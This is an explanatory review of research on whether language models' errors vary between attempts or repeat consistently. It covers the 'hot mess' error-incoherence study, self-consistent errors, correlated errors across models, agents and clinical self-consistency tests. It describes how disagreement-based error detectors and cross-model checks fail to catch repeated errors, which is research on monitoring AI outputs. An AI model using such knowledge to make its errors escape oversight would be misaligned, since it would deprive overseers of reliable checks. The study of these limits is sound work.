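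| Hard | Small | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 33% |
| Hard | Large | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 43% |
| Easy | Small | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 50% |
| Easy | Large | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 33% |

On hard questions, error-incoherence rises from 33% for the small model to 43% for the large one, but the chance that two attempts disagree falls from 20% to 12%. The large model is more consistent on both easy and hard questions.

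*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on paraphrased questions from four datasets. It also found that larger models changed their answers less often. Models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent too, but considerable instability remained.

In the invented figures, variance is twice as high on hard questions as on easy ones for the small model, and six times as high for the large model. If the two groups are the same size, the hard questions' share of all variation grows from 67% to 86%. That share grows whenever variance falls more slowly on hard questions, whether or not error-incoherence rises. The shallower slopes Hägele and colleagues measured are therefore better evidence of clustering than error-incoherence is. Bias squared fell at a similar rate in every group, which looks more like thinning.

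Difficulty alone could produce this clustering. Suppose a model alternates between the right answer to a question and one wrong answer, which it gives with probability q. Bias squared is then 2q² and variance is 2q(1 − q). If a better model lowers q from 0.6 to 0.4 on a hard question, bias squared falls from 0.72 to 0.32 while variance stays at 0.48. If it lowers q from 0.3 to 0.1 on an easier question, variance falls from 0.42 to 0.18. Answers vary most when a model is right about half the time, and improving models reach this point on the hard questions, so variance can fall more slowly there even if the models have no blind spot.

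The same arithmetic does not explain the results on easy questions. In this two-answer case, error-incoherence equals the model's accuracy, 1 − q, so it should rise with size on easy questions too, but it fell. A likely reason is that larger models stop making most of their occasional mistakes on easy questions, which leaves a few that they make on nearly every attempt. This explanation fits other evidence that self-consistent errors do not shrink as models grow. Some of these repeated errors may be correct answers marked wrong. Hägele and colleagues assume that the exam's answer key is always right, so where the key is wrong, a model that reliably gives the true answer adds to the measured bias.

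### Whether long reasoning marks hard questions

These results depend on reasoning length as a measure of difficulty. Questions that led one Qwen3 model to reason at length tended to do the same for the others, and average lengths also correlated across models from different companies. But reasoning lengths did not match human judgements well, so "hard" here means hard for a language model. On GPQA, which includes difficulty ratings from people, models reasoned for about equally long on questions in the three hardest categories.

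The choice of reference model may also exaggerate the trend. Qwen3-32B both sorted the questions and was the largest model compared. If it reasons longest on questions where its answers vary most, the "hard" group will contain questions on which it is unusually variable, and variance will seem to fall less with size than it does. The correlation between models limits this problem but does not remove it. Sorting the questions by the accuracy of a model from another family would be a simple check.

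Reasoning length may be a worse measure of difficulty on unfamiliar problems. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that it was somewhat related to difficulty on problems similar to a model's training data, but unrelated on problems with a different structure. Exam questions are familiar to language models, so the measure may work for MMLU but fail on the new kinds of problem that people would most want a superhuman model to solve.

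Longer reasoning is also associated with higher error-incoherence when the question stays the same. Hägele and colleagues split each model's attempts at a question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. In contrast, telling a model to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model tested except Claude Sonnet 4. When a model reasons for longer without being told to, the extra length may be a sign that it is unsure, rather than a cause of its varying answers.

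*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers another explanation, which is that a short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one can make more of them look plausible. The extra variation would then come from the questions and would not be evidence about the models. This is a fair objection to conclusions about how AI systems think, but it matters less to a tester who wants to know where answers vary, because the correlation is useful whatever its cause.

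### Repeated attempts are not related questions

The variance in this study is between attempts at the same question, but inconsistency between related questions can be larger. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested four models on about 400 questions from three datasets, with seven equivalent wordings per question and five attempts per wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% between wordings and 6.6% within one wording. In the remaining combination, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, so its answers could rarely differ in correctness.

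Averaging reduces the variation between attempts but doesn't change the bias. Averaging the probabilities from E independent attempts divides the variance by E. In the example with options A and B, averaging four attempts would reduce the variance from 0.48 to 0.12 and error-incoherence from 60% to 27%. Averaging 16 attempts would reduce error-incoherence to about 9%. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this on GPQA with OpenAI's o4-mini, using 320 answers to each question and averaging up to 32 at a time. The variance fell in proportion to 1/E, and the bias stayed the same.

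Contradictions can remain after averaging, as Yuan and colleagues found in GPT-5.1's forecasts of mutually exclusive outcomes. Another experiment by Hägele and colleagues comes closer than the exams to testing for such contradictions. They trained small transformers, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by taking small steps downhill. Each model then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, always following its own most likely prediction, so any scatter in the end points came from the different starting points and not from chance. The function has only one lowest point, so runs that end in different places cannot all be right.

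As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The average of the models' end points moved closer to the correct point, but the scatter around that average shrank less, so error-incoherence rose. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. The experiment is well controlled, but its models are thousands of times smaller than Qwen3-32B and perform a single task, so it is weak evidence about how a language model's contradictions are distributed.

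Another limit of the exam results, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, is that measuring bias requires a known correct answer. If nobody can check the answer to a question, a tester can still measure how much a model's answers vary, but not what share of the error comes from that variation. The study does not compare checkable subjects with uncheckable ones, so it does not show whether variation is concentrated where answers are hard to verify.

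### The dispute over the study

In the most detailed criticism, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), LessWrong user RobertM objects to the name of the measure, which Hägele and colleagues originally called "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent has actions or beliefs that do not fit together, and the measure does not capture that. One of the researchers replied that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise description. The researchers' revised blog post mostly uses "error incoherence".

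RobertM also argued that the study's summary was selective, because error-incoherence stayed level or fell with size in most experiments and the rises for Qwen3 "look like noise". Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, replied that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of the three main settings show a robust rise. Those two are the bowl experiment and a survey in which one small group ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. The survey measured opinions about behaviour, not errors. For language models answering questions, the mixed results support only Sohl-Dickstein's more cautious claim that greater intelligence does not consistently reduce error-incoherence.

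RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It would almost never make mistakes, but its error-incoherence would be nearly 100%, because that measures variance's share of the error rather than the amount of error. RobertM saw no reason to find this reassuring about the model's goals. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model would be safer than one with mostly systematic errors, because its bad behaviour would not be the same across copies of the model or over time. Both can be right, since RobertM's point is about how often the model fails and Sohl-Dickstein's is about what the failures have in common.

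Error-incoherence rises with the length of reasoning on tasks as different as science exams and software repair, and Hägele and colleagues consider this their most robust finding. In the comments, another reader called the main result trivial, arguing that harder tasks bring more mistakes and that mistakes are variance. That argument fails because a mistake that a model makes on every attempt counts entirely as bias, and in the two-answer case, a harder question has a lower error-incoherence.

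### Solving the hard problem and missing the easy one

An earlier test found that models were inconsistent on questions they should have been able to answer easily. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, built 732 pairs of questions in which the harder one requires everything the easier one does and more. An easy question might ask how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The hard version adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks how many windows there are.

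Their consistency score is the probability that a model solves the easy question, given that it has solved the hard one. If P(a) and P(b) are its chances of solving the easy and hard questions in a pair, the score is

sum of P(a) × P(b) over all pairs / sum of P(b) over all pairs

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average score across three subjects, at 92.2%, followed by Llama 3 70B at 91.9% and Claude 3 Opus at 91.8%. The much weaker Llama 2 7B scored 65.5%. All these models are now old, but the scores show how a model that handles hard questions can still get easy ones wrong. The table gives error rates for GPT-4 Turbo. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

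| Subject | Easy question wrong | Easy question wrong, given that the hard one is right | Share of easy errors that occur with the hard one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 15.8% | 8.2% | 39% |
| Code | 14.5% | 11.9% | 66% |
| Mathematics | 3.8% | 3.2% | 78% |

In mathematics, GPT-4 Turbo answered the harder version correctly in about three quarters of the cases where it got the easy question wrong, so a lack of skill cannot explain those errors. Yang and colleagues examined individual cases and found slips such as using the figure for the wrong day, counting from day one instead of day zero, and continuing to calculate after reaching the answer.

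Yang and colleagues also estimated how consistent each model was for its level of accuracy. Their scale runs from models for which solving the hard question makes solving the easy one no more likely, to models for which the easy question is easier by the same margin in every pair. On code, GPT-4 Turbo was only 35% of the way up this scale, while the weaker Llama 2 70B was 82% of the way up. GPT-4 Turbo made far fewer errors on easy questions, but difficulty was a weaker predictor of which ones it got wrong. This is closer to inconsistencies becoming rarer throughout than to their clustering on hard questions. Yang and colleagues add that different models were inconsistent on entirely different questions, whereas shared difficulty would make them inconsistent on the same ones.

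Some of these failures are probably random, since the score counts a single unlucky attempt at an easy question the same as a mistake the model always makes. The scores may also be too high, because the easy questions came from public datasets that could have been in the models' training data. The test is not strictly a consistency check, because the tester has to know that the answer to the hard question is right.

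Other failures on easy questions are systematic. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered well-known logic and mathematics puzzles so that the answer became trivial. Leading models of the time, including reasoning models, solved the original puzzles but tended to fail the trivial versions, often in ways that suggested they had memorised the originals. They failed even when they could solve differently described problems that required the same logic. Difficulty cannot explain these errors, because the models get harder questions right, so this group of questions meets the definition of a blind spot. A tester who searched only hard questions would miss these errors.

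## Wrong answers that models repeat every time

As models get larger, they seem to stop making most of their occasional mistakes on easy exam questions but continue to make those that occur on nearly every attempt. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted such mistakes in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model gives it every time they ask the same question. Asking again cannot reveal these errors because the answer never changes.

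### Errors that larger models keep

The test starts with the answer a model gives when it always picks its most probable next word. If that answer is wrong, the researchers ask the question 15 more times at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature sets how random a model's word choices are, from 0 for no randomness to 1 for choices that follow its probabilities exactly. A separate program treats two answers as equivalent if each implies the other. The error is self-consistent if all 15 answers are equivalent to the original wrong one, and inconsistent otherwise.

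Tan and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four Llama 3 models, with 1 to 70 billion, on questions from SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (trivia). As the models grew, the number of inconsistent errors fell sharply, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of all errors.

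The number of self-consistent errors can stay level even if large and small models make different mistakes. Larger models may correct some of these errors while settling on a single wrong answer to other questions. Mistakes in the answer key could also keep the count from falling, just as they can add to measured bias. The researchers compared 300 of their automatic grades with human ones and found one disagreement, but this comparison did not test the answer key.

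The low temperature also makes errors look more fixed than they are. Sampling at 0.5 squares the probabilities of the possible next words and rescales them to sum to one. Two words with probabilities of 90% and 10% then have probabilities of about 98.8% and 1.2%. If an answer depends on that one choice, all 15 repeats will match about 83% of the time, compared with 21% at a temperature of 1. Some self-consistent errors are therefore answers that the model strongly favors but would not always give at a higher temperature.

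A model that repeats a wrong answer to one wording of a question may not repeat it when the question is reworded. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) separates persistent errors, which a model makes however the prompt is phrased, from errors that depend on the prompt. Tan and colleagues used one wording per question, so their count may include both kinds. Paraphrasing or negating the questions might still expose some of the errors they counted.

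### Why agreement misses them

Semantic entropy is a widely used way of detecting errors from disagreement. It samples several answers to a question, groups them by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are. In its simplest form, if p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is

H = −(sum of p × ln p over all groups)

Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0. If six answers are "Paris", three "Lyon" and one "Marseille", the entropy is about 0.90. The method treats high entropy as a sign of error.

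Tan and colleagues scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

| Detector | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
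| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe combined with a second model's | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three training-free detectors on inconsistent errors, but it did no better than about chance on self-consistent ones. Across four models and both question sets, it scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Much of this drop follows from how self-consistent errors are defined. They have almost no entropy, while right answers sometimes vary, so the method rates many right answers as more likely to be wrong than the errors.

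The other rows are more informative, because those detectors do not compare repeated answers and still did worse. The probe dropped from 0.92 to 0.79 even though it was trained on answers already marked right or wrong, which suggests that self-consistent errors resemble correct answers inside the model as well as in its output.

Tan and colleagues do not establish the cause, but suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) provides evidence that later training plays a role. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models, which have learned only to continue text, and 0.51 on models further trained to follow instructions. When the researchers sampled ten new answers to questions on which the instruction-trained models had been confidently wrong, 68.4% of the errors recurred with the identical invented name or thing. Confident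 errors were also disproportionately common on less well-known subjects, so errors can cluster by subject without causing disagreement between a model's answers.

High agreement can also be misleading on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 attempts per question. On the GPQA science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer on at least 80% of its attempts in 77% of cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini did so in 62% of cases, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The larger model was more consistent but not more accurate. Overall, its majority answers were right 48% of the time, compared with 52% for the smaller model.

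A small follow-up on 48 questions found a similar pattern in Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.7 gave more consistent answers than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but was slightly less accurate, and 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% of Sonnet's. Ding warns that some GPQA questions appear to be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct, which would inflate all these error rates.

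Some of this agreement disappears when the answer options are reordered. Ding shuffled the four options in 48 questions and compared the majority answers. GPT-4.1 chose the same content in every order on only 56% of questions, and GPT-4.1 mini on 35%. Part of the models' agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list. A consistency check that reorders the options can detect this preference, which resampling cannot.

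### What step-by-step reasoning changes

The Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models in Tan and colleagues' test were not trained to reason at length before answering. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) isolated the effect of reasoning by using two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without it. Each model uses the same network in both cases, so differences in training or size cannot explain the results.

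Each model answered 1,171 mathematics, science and general knowledge problems eight times. Althoubi then calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model gives n wrong answers to a problem, and n(a) of them are the particular answer a, this probability is

C = sum over a of n(a) × (n(a) − 1) / (n × (n − 1))

If three of five wrong answers are identical and the other two are unique, C = 6/20 = 0.3. The average C rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons (two models on five sets of problems), typically by about 0.13. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA. The result also held in all nine comparisons that had enough problems on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning.

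Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. In most comparisons, this change was larger than the rise in C, so the total number of repeated errors probably fell, even though a given wrong answer became more likely to recur. In Tan and colleagues' study, by contrast, larger models did not make fewer self-consistent errors.

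Agreement was still a good detector when Althoubi tested it on all errors, not only the most consistent ones, though it was weaker with reasoning. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.95 without reasoning and 0.92 with it. On the other four sets, its AUROC was 0.87 without reasoning and 0.81 with it.

### Agents that make the same mistake

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, looked for repeated errors in agents, which are language models that use tools over several steps. Four models answered 200 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from more than one article. The agents could search for titles, retrieve an article's text or submit an answer, and they made ten attempts at each question. Mehta counts a question as consistent if the agent used at most two different sequences of actions across the ten attempts, and as consistently wrong if the majority answer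 was also wrong.

The table orders the results by accuracy. The last two columns come from Mehta's published figures, and Mehta also states the 61% and 25%.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of disagreement as a detector | Consistently wrong, share of questions | Other wrong majority answers, share of questions | Consistently wrong, share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 0.619 | 10.0% | 6.5% | 61% |
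| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 0.688 | 9.0% | 10.5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 0.714 | 5.5% | 16.5% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 0.775 | 9.0% | 19.3% | 32% |

Disagreement detected failures less well in the more accurate models. Errors outside the consistently wrong group fell by about two thirds from Gemini to Claude, while the consistently wrong group did not shrink. This resembles Tan and colleagues' result, although four models from four companies cannot establish a trend. Mehta also reports each model's AUROC using the measure of disagreement that worked best for that model, so the figures do not all use the same measure.

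The contrast between Claude and Llama is partly due to Claude being more consistent overall. Claude was consistent on 155 of the 200 questions and Llama on 61, so more of Claude's answers, right or wrong, fall in the consistent group, including most of its errors. Consistency was no worse a sign of accuracy in Claude, which was right 86% of the time when it was consistent, compared with 82% for Llama.

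Some of the repeated answers that were marked wrong were correct. Mehta classed 36 questions as hard because the four models averaged below 40% on them. Models acted consistently in 61 cases on these questions, and the automatic scoring marked 52 of them wrong. About 30% of the 52 were correct answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the key had "Pasek & Paul". Under the original scoring, consistent behaviour on hard questions went with lower accuracy in three of the four models, but under more lenient scoring it went with higher accuracy in all four. The 61% and 25% in the table use the original scoring.

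Consistently wrong answers were concentrated on the hard questions. Mehta's percentages imply 67 such cases, more than three quarters of them on the hard questions, which made up 18% of all questions. This is partly circular, because a question that several models consistently get wrong counts as hard by definition.

### Whether a second model makes the same mistakes

If a model repeats an error every time, a different model might still get the question right. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

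They used this difference to build a better detector. It gives the first model's answer to a second model, reads the second model's internal activity with another probe and combines the two scores:

combined score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

The weight λ is the value that works best on a separate set of answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the second model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gain depended on the second model's size. Models with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC from 0.825 to between 0.836 and 0.845, and models with 70 billion or more raised it to between 0.869 and 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best λ was 1, so the first model's probe added nothing. Much of the benefit seems to come from having a stronger model check a weaker one, which isn't possible for the strongest model.

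Other studies find much more overlap between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Among 349 other models, tested mostly on questions with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. Some of the overlap may come from undisclosed shared origins. One pair of models from different companies gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

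*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. It compared each model only with others of similar ability from different developers, so copying within a company does not explain the result.

Tan and colleagues' 9.6% is compatible with Kim and colleagues' 60% because the two studies measure overlap differently. Kim and colleagues count only cases where both models are wrong. Tan and colleagues start from one model's errors and require the other to be wrong, to give the same answer and to repeat it every time. As an invented example, suppose that the second model is wrong on 25% of those questions, matches the first model's answer in 60% of these cases, and repeats it every time in 64% of the matches. The overlap on Tan and colleagues' measure is then 0.25 ×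 0.60 × 0.64 = 9.6%, although the models give the same answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong. Open-ended questions also allow a wider range of wrong answers than multiple-choice ones. Tan and colleagues report the overlap for only one pair of models, so their figure can't show whether it grows with capability.

More recent measurements confirm that models' errors overlap, but by amounts that vary widely. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. They scored each pair of models from 0, if the two shared no more wrong answers than expected, to 1, if they shared as many as possible. The expected number accounts for some wrong options attracting most models. They also measured how alike each pair's writing was, by how well a compression program could use one model's text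 to shorten the other's. The pairs that wrote most alike averaged 0.167, and the least alike averaged 0.086. The choice of second model therefore matters, but even quite different models tended to share more wrong answers than expected.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. All the models were wrong on only 1.6% of questions, so some other model had the right answer for about five sixths of the best model's errors. Comparing models could reveal most of those errors, even though voting would not correct them. But weaker models also disagree with the best one when it is right, which makes its errors harder to identify.

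Models share errors on numerical estimates as well as on multiple-choice questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for such estimates. After the researchers limited the influence of extreme questions, the average errors of two models correlated at about 0.65, and models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. Once they removed each question's average error and differences between runs, the remaining variation was almost uncorrelated. Averaging many answers would therefore remove the random part of the error but leave most of the shared part.

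### Whether these results conflict with the exam results

Self-consistent errors have no variance, so they lower error-incoherence. If larger models keep these errors and lose the inconsistent ones, error-incoherence should fall as models get larger. In Qwen3, however, it tended to rise with size on the hardest exam questions. The table shows an invented example with 100 questions. For each question in the inconsistent group, the model gives the same wrong answer on half its attempts.

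| Model | Questions with self-consistent errors | Questions with inconsistent errors | Bias squared | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| Large | 10 | 10 | 25 | 5 | 17% |

This fall matches what Hägele and colleagues found on easy questions. They sorted questions by length of reasoning, and SciQ and TriviaQA probably resemble their easy group, because most questions in both datasets require a model to recall one fact, which takes little reasoning. If so, the two studies don't conflict, because they agree on easy questions and only one of them covers hard ones. Tan and colleagues did not split their questions by difficulty, though, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

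Hägele and colleagues found that bias fell steadily with model size in every group of questions, including the easy ones. If the number of self-consistent errors stayed constant, however, bias could not fall below a certain level, which is 20 in the invented example. Both findings can hold over the range of sizes tested, because losing inconsistent errors also reduces bias, but they cannot both continue indefinitely.

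Althoubi's result may also be compatible with the finding that longer reasoning goes with higher error-incoherence, because the two measures can move separately. If a model is right on five of eight attempts and gives the same wrong answer on the other three, C is 1 because its wrong answers always match. Its error-incoherence is still 62.5%, because some attempts are right and others are wrong. Althoubi also compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter reasoning on the same question.

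Easy questions are a less likely explanation for Ding's results, because GPQA is difficult. GPT-4.1 repeated its answers more than the smaller model in its family and was wrong about as often. The models Ding compared did not have the long reasoning of the Qwen3 models, which may explain the difference. Either way, hard questions do not always make a stronger model's errors more variable.

The results on agents fit even less well. Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rises with the number of actions, so agents' errors should vary because agents work through several steps. Within each model, Mehta's data are consistent with this, as questions that took more steps also produced more distinct sequences of actions, with rank correlations between 0.50 and 0.74. Between models, however, the most accurate one had the largest share of consistently wrong answers, mostly on hard questions.

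The tasks may have been too short for variation to build up, since the agents averaged only four to five steps. But in a second test by Mehta, on software repair, Claude averaged 53 steps to Llama's 28, and its step count still varied much less between attempts (by 18% of the average, against 69% for Llama). Differences in training could make one company's model steadier than another's at any task length. In addition, Mehta's measure is based on the agents' actions, and two attempts with the same actions can end in different answers, so a high share of consistently wrong questions does not necessarily mean low error-incoherence.

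## Clinical mistakes and agreement with oneself

Asking a question again cannot expose a mistake that a model makes every time, but asking the model to review its answer might. Many AI systems depend on this kind of review, such as coding agents that check their own code for bugs. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured how often models agree with themselves in such a review and compared the results with how often they made clinical mistakes that medical experts had confirmed.

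### Models judging their own work

A generator–evaluator test checks whether a model is consistent with itself. The model produces something that should have a particular property, then judges in a separate request whether it does. If a model writes a haiku when asked for one and then classifies the poem as not a haiku, either the poem or the classification is wrong.

Such failures used to be common. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) reported that ChatGPT answered 15 to 7 + 8 and then called "7+8=15" false, and that GPT-4 agreed with itself only 76% of the time. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to produce examples of concepts and then judge those examples, and found inconsistency in every model it examined.

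In "none of the above", one of the 12 tests Mancoridis and Hitzig used, a model must change a multiple-choice question so that every original option is wrong, then add "None of the above" as an option. The instructions give the example of changing "What is 3 + 5?", with the options 8, 9, 10 and 11, to "What is 3 + 15?". The model then answers its own question and passes if it picks "None of the above". It can fail by answering a good question wrongly or by writing a question whose answer is still among the original options.

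With five options, a random guess passes a fifth of the time, so the researchers adjusted each score for chance:

score = (pass rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate)

A score of 0 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect agreement. On "none of the above", Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, so GPT-5.2 picked the right option on about 30% of the questions it had written.

The full results cover ten models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, with 491 concepts and 3,951 test instances. In a second multiple-choice test, the model must change a question so that a different option becomes correct. The other ten tests end in a yes/no judgement, and the table gives their average scores.

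| What the model must produce | What it must then judge | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| An example with at least one false attribute | Does some attribute not apply? | 0.91 |
| An example of a concept | Is it valid? | 0.89 |
| A wrong answer with wrong reasoning | Are both wrong? | 0.79 |
| An example with true attributes | Do they all apply? | 0.78 |
| Properties that a concept reliably has | Does it have them all? | 0.77 |
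| Something that is not an example of a concept | Is it invalid? | 0.67 |
| A right answer with right reasoning | Are both right? | 0.66 |
| A list of examples | Are they all valid? | 0.60 |
| A right answer with wrong reasoning | Is only the reasoning wrong? | 0.58 |
| A right answer with incomplete reasoning | Is the reasoning incomplete? | −0.08 |

Agreement ranges from nearly perfect to slightly worse than chance. Randomness between attempts explains little of this range, because when the researchers ran 200 instances five times each, an average of 92% of the verdicts on an instance matched the most common one.

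Some of the failures look like strict judging rather than confusion about a concept. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected about 61% of its own lists of true attributes, but it also rejected every list in which it had deliberately included a false one.

### Clinical mistakes and the comparison between models

The clinical mistakes come from Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*. They had language models play doctor and patient, then used other models to find the doctor's mistakes and turn each into a short patient scenario. They kept a scenario if GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the mistake. Medical experts confirmed 215 of these, including four duplicates. In one scenario, a patient's seizures have increased from monthly to weekly after a medication change. A model advised contacting a neurologist "today or tomorrow", when the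 patient needed same-day contact or emergency care.

Mancoridis and Hitzig grouped the mistakes under 49 medical concepts, such as triage, asthma and bleeding risk. For each model and concept, they calculated the share of mistakes the model repeated, its average score on the 12 generator–evaluator tests, and its accuracy on related questions from MedQA, a medical exam. This gave 440 model–concept pairs. They had to drop Gemini 3 Pro, so the pairs appear to cover nine models.

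They then fitted this equation, in which the β terms are the numbers to be estimated:

log-odds of repeating a mistake = β₀ + β₁ × exam accuracy + β₂ × consistency score

Controlling for exam accuracy lets us compare models with similar medical knowledge, at least as the exam measures it. A positive β₂ means more consistent models repeat more mistakes.

| Comparison | β₂ | Standard error | p-value |
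|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, errors grouped by concept | 1.116 | 0.224 | below 0.000001 |
| All pairs, errors grouped by concept and model | 1.116 | 0.533 | 0.036 |
| Within each model | 0.147 | 0.334 | 0.66 |

In Proniakin and colleagues' results, these nine models repeated about 70% of the mistakes on average. From that baseline, a coefficient of 1.116 means that a model with a consistency score 0.2 higher would repeat about 74%. The effect is modest, but a developer choosing a dependable model would hope for the opposite.

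The second row is more trustworthy than the first. A model's results on different concepts are related, so 440 pairs from nine models contain much less information than 440 pairs from separate models would. Grouping the errors by model accounts for this and more than doubles the standard error. But nine is a small number of groups, and *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to such methods for economists, warns that they often need a good deal of care. A common adjustment for few groups would raise the p-value from 0.036 to about 0.07.

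### No link within a single model

The last row of the table matters most to someone looking for errors, who usually has one model and wants to know which of its answers to distrust.

To make the comparison within models, Mancoridis and Hitzig added fixed effects, which give each model its own baseline rate of mistakes and so remove any overall difference between models. They could then test whether GPT-5, for example, repeats more mistakes on the concepts where it is more consistent.

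An invented example shows how the two comparisons can differ. Suppose one model has consistency scores of 0.5 and 0.7 on two concepts and repeats 60% of the mistakes on both. Another scores 0.7 and 0.9 and repeats 80% on both. Across all four model-concept pairs, higher consistency goes with repeating more of the mistakes. But within either model, the score doesn't help predict where the mistakes are, because the percentage is the same for both concepts.

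The actual results are close to this. With fixed effects, β₂ falls from 1.116 to 0.147 and is no longer distinguishable from zero. Leaving out any one of the 12 tests gave the same result, with estimates between 0.001 and 0.250. Using these scores to decide which medical concepts to examine would have given a tester no measurable benefit.

However, this is weak evidence that no link exists. The 95% interval runs from about −0.51 to 0.80, which is consistent with a moderate link in either direction. The scores for single concepts are also very noisy. The published spread of these scores implies that each test ran only once per model and concept, so each score rests on 12 pass-or-fail results. If results on different tests were independent, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.19, and their actual standard deviation is 0.21. Most of the variation therefore reflects which tests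 a model happened to pass, and such noise pulls an estimated coefficient towards zero.

The mistake rates are also imprecise, because many of them are based on few mistakes. Many mistakes fall under several concepts and count only fractionally towards each. With this weighting, half of the pairs have fewer than 1.7 mistakes.

### How solid the link between models is

A model's tendency to say yes could be mistaken for consistency. In all ten yes/no tests, "yes" is the answer that counts as consistent, even when the model has to produce something false. A model that always said yes and guessed on the two multiple-choice tests would average 0.83, well above the actual average of 0.66 in the clinical comparison. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues warned of this problem in 2023 and varied which answer counted as consistent. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that more work is needed to distinguish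 this tendency from real consistency.

The models admitted that their reasoning was incomplete less than half the time, so they do not always say yes. But the comparison would be distorted if some models said yes more readily than others. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that putting questions in a yes/no format significantly changes models' answers. Models can also lean towards "no", as Qwen3.8-27B did on statements and their negations.

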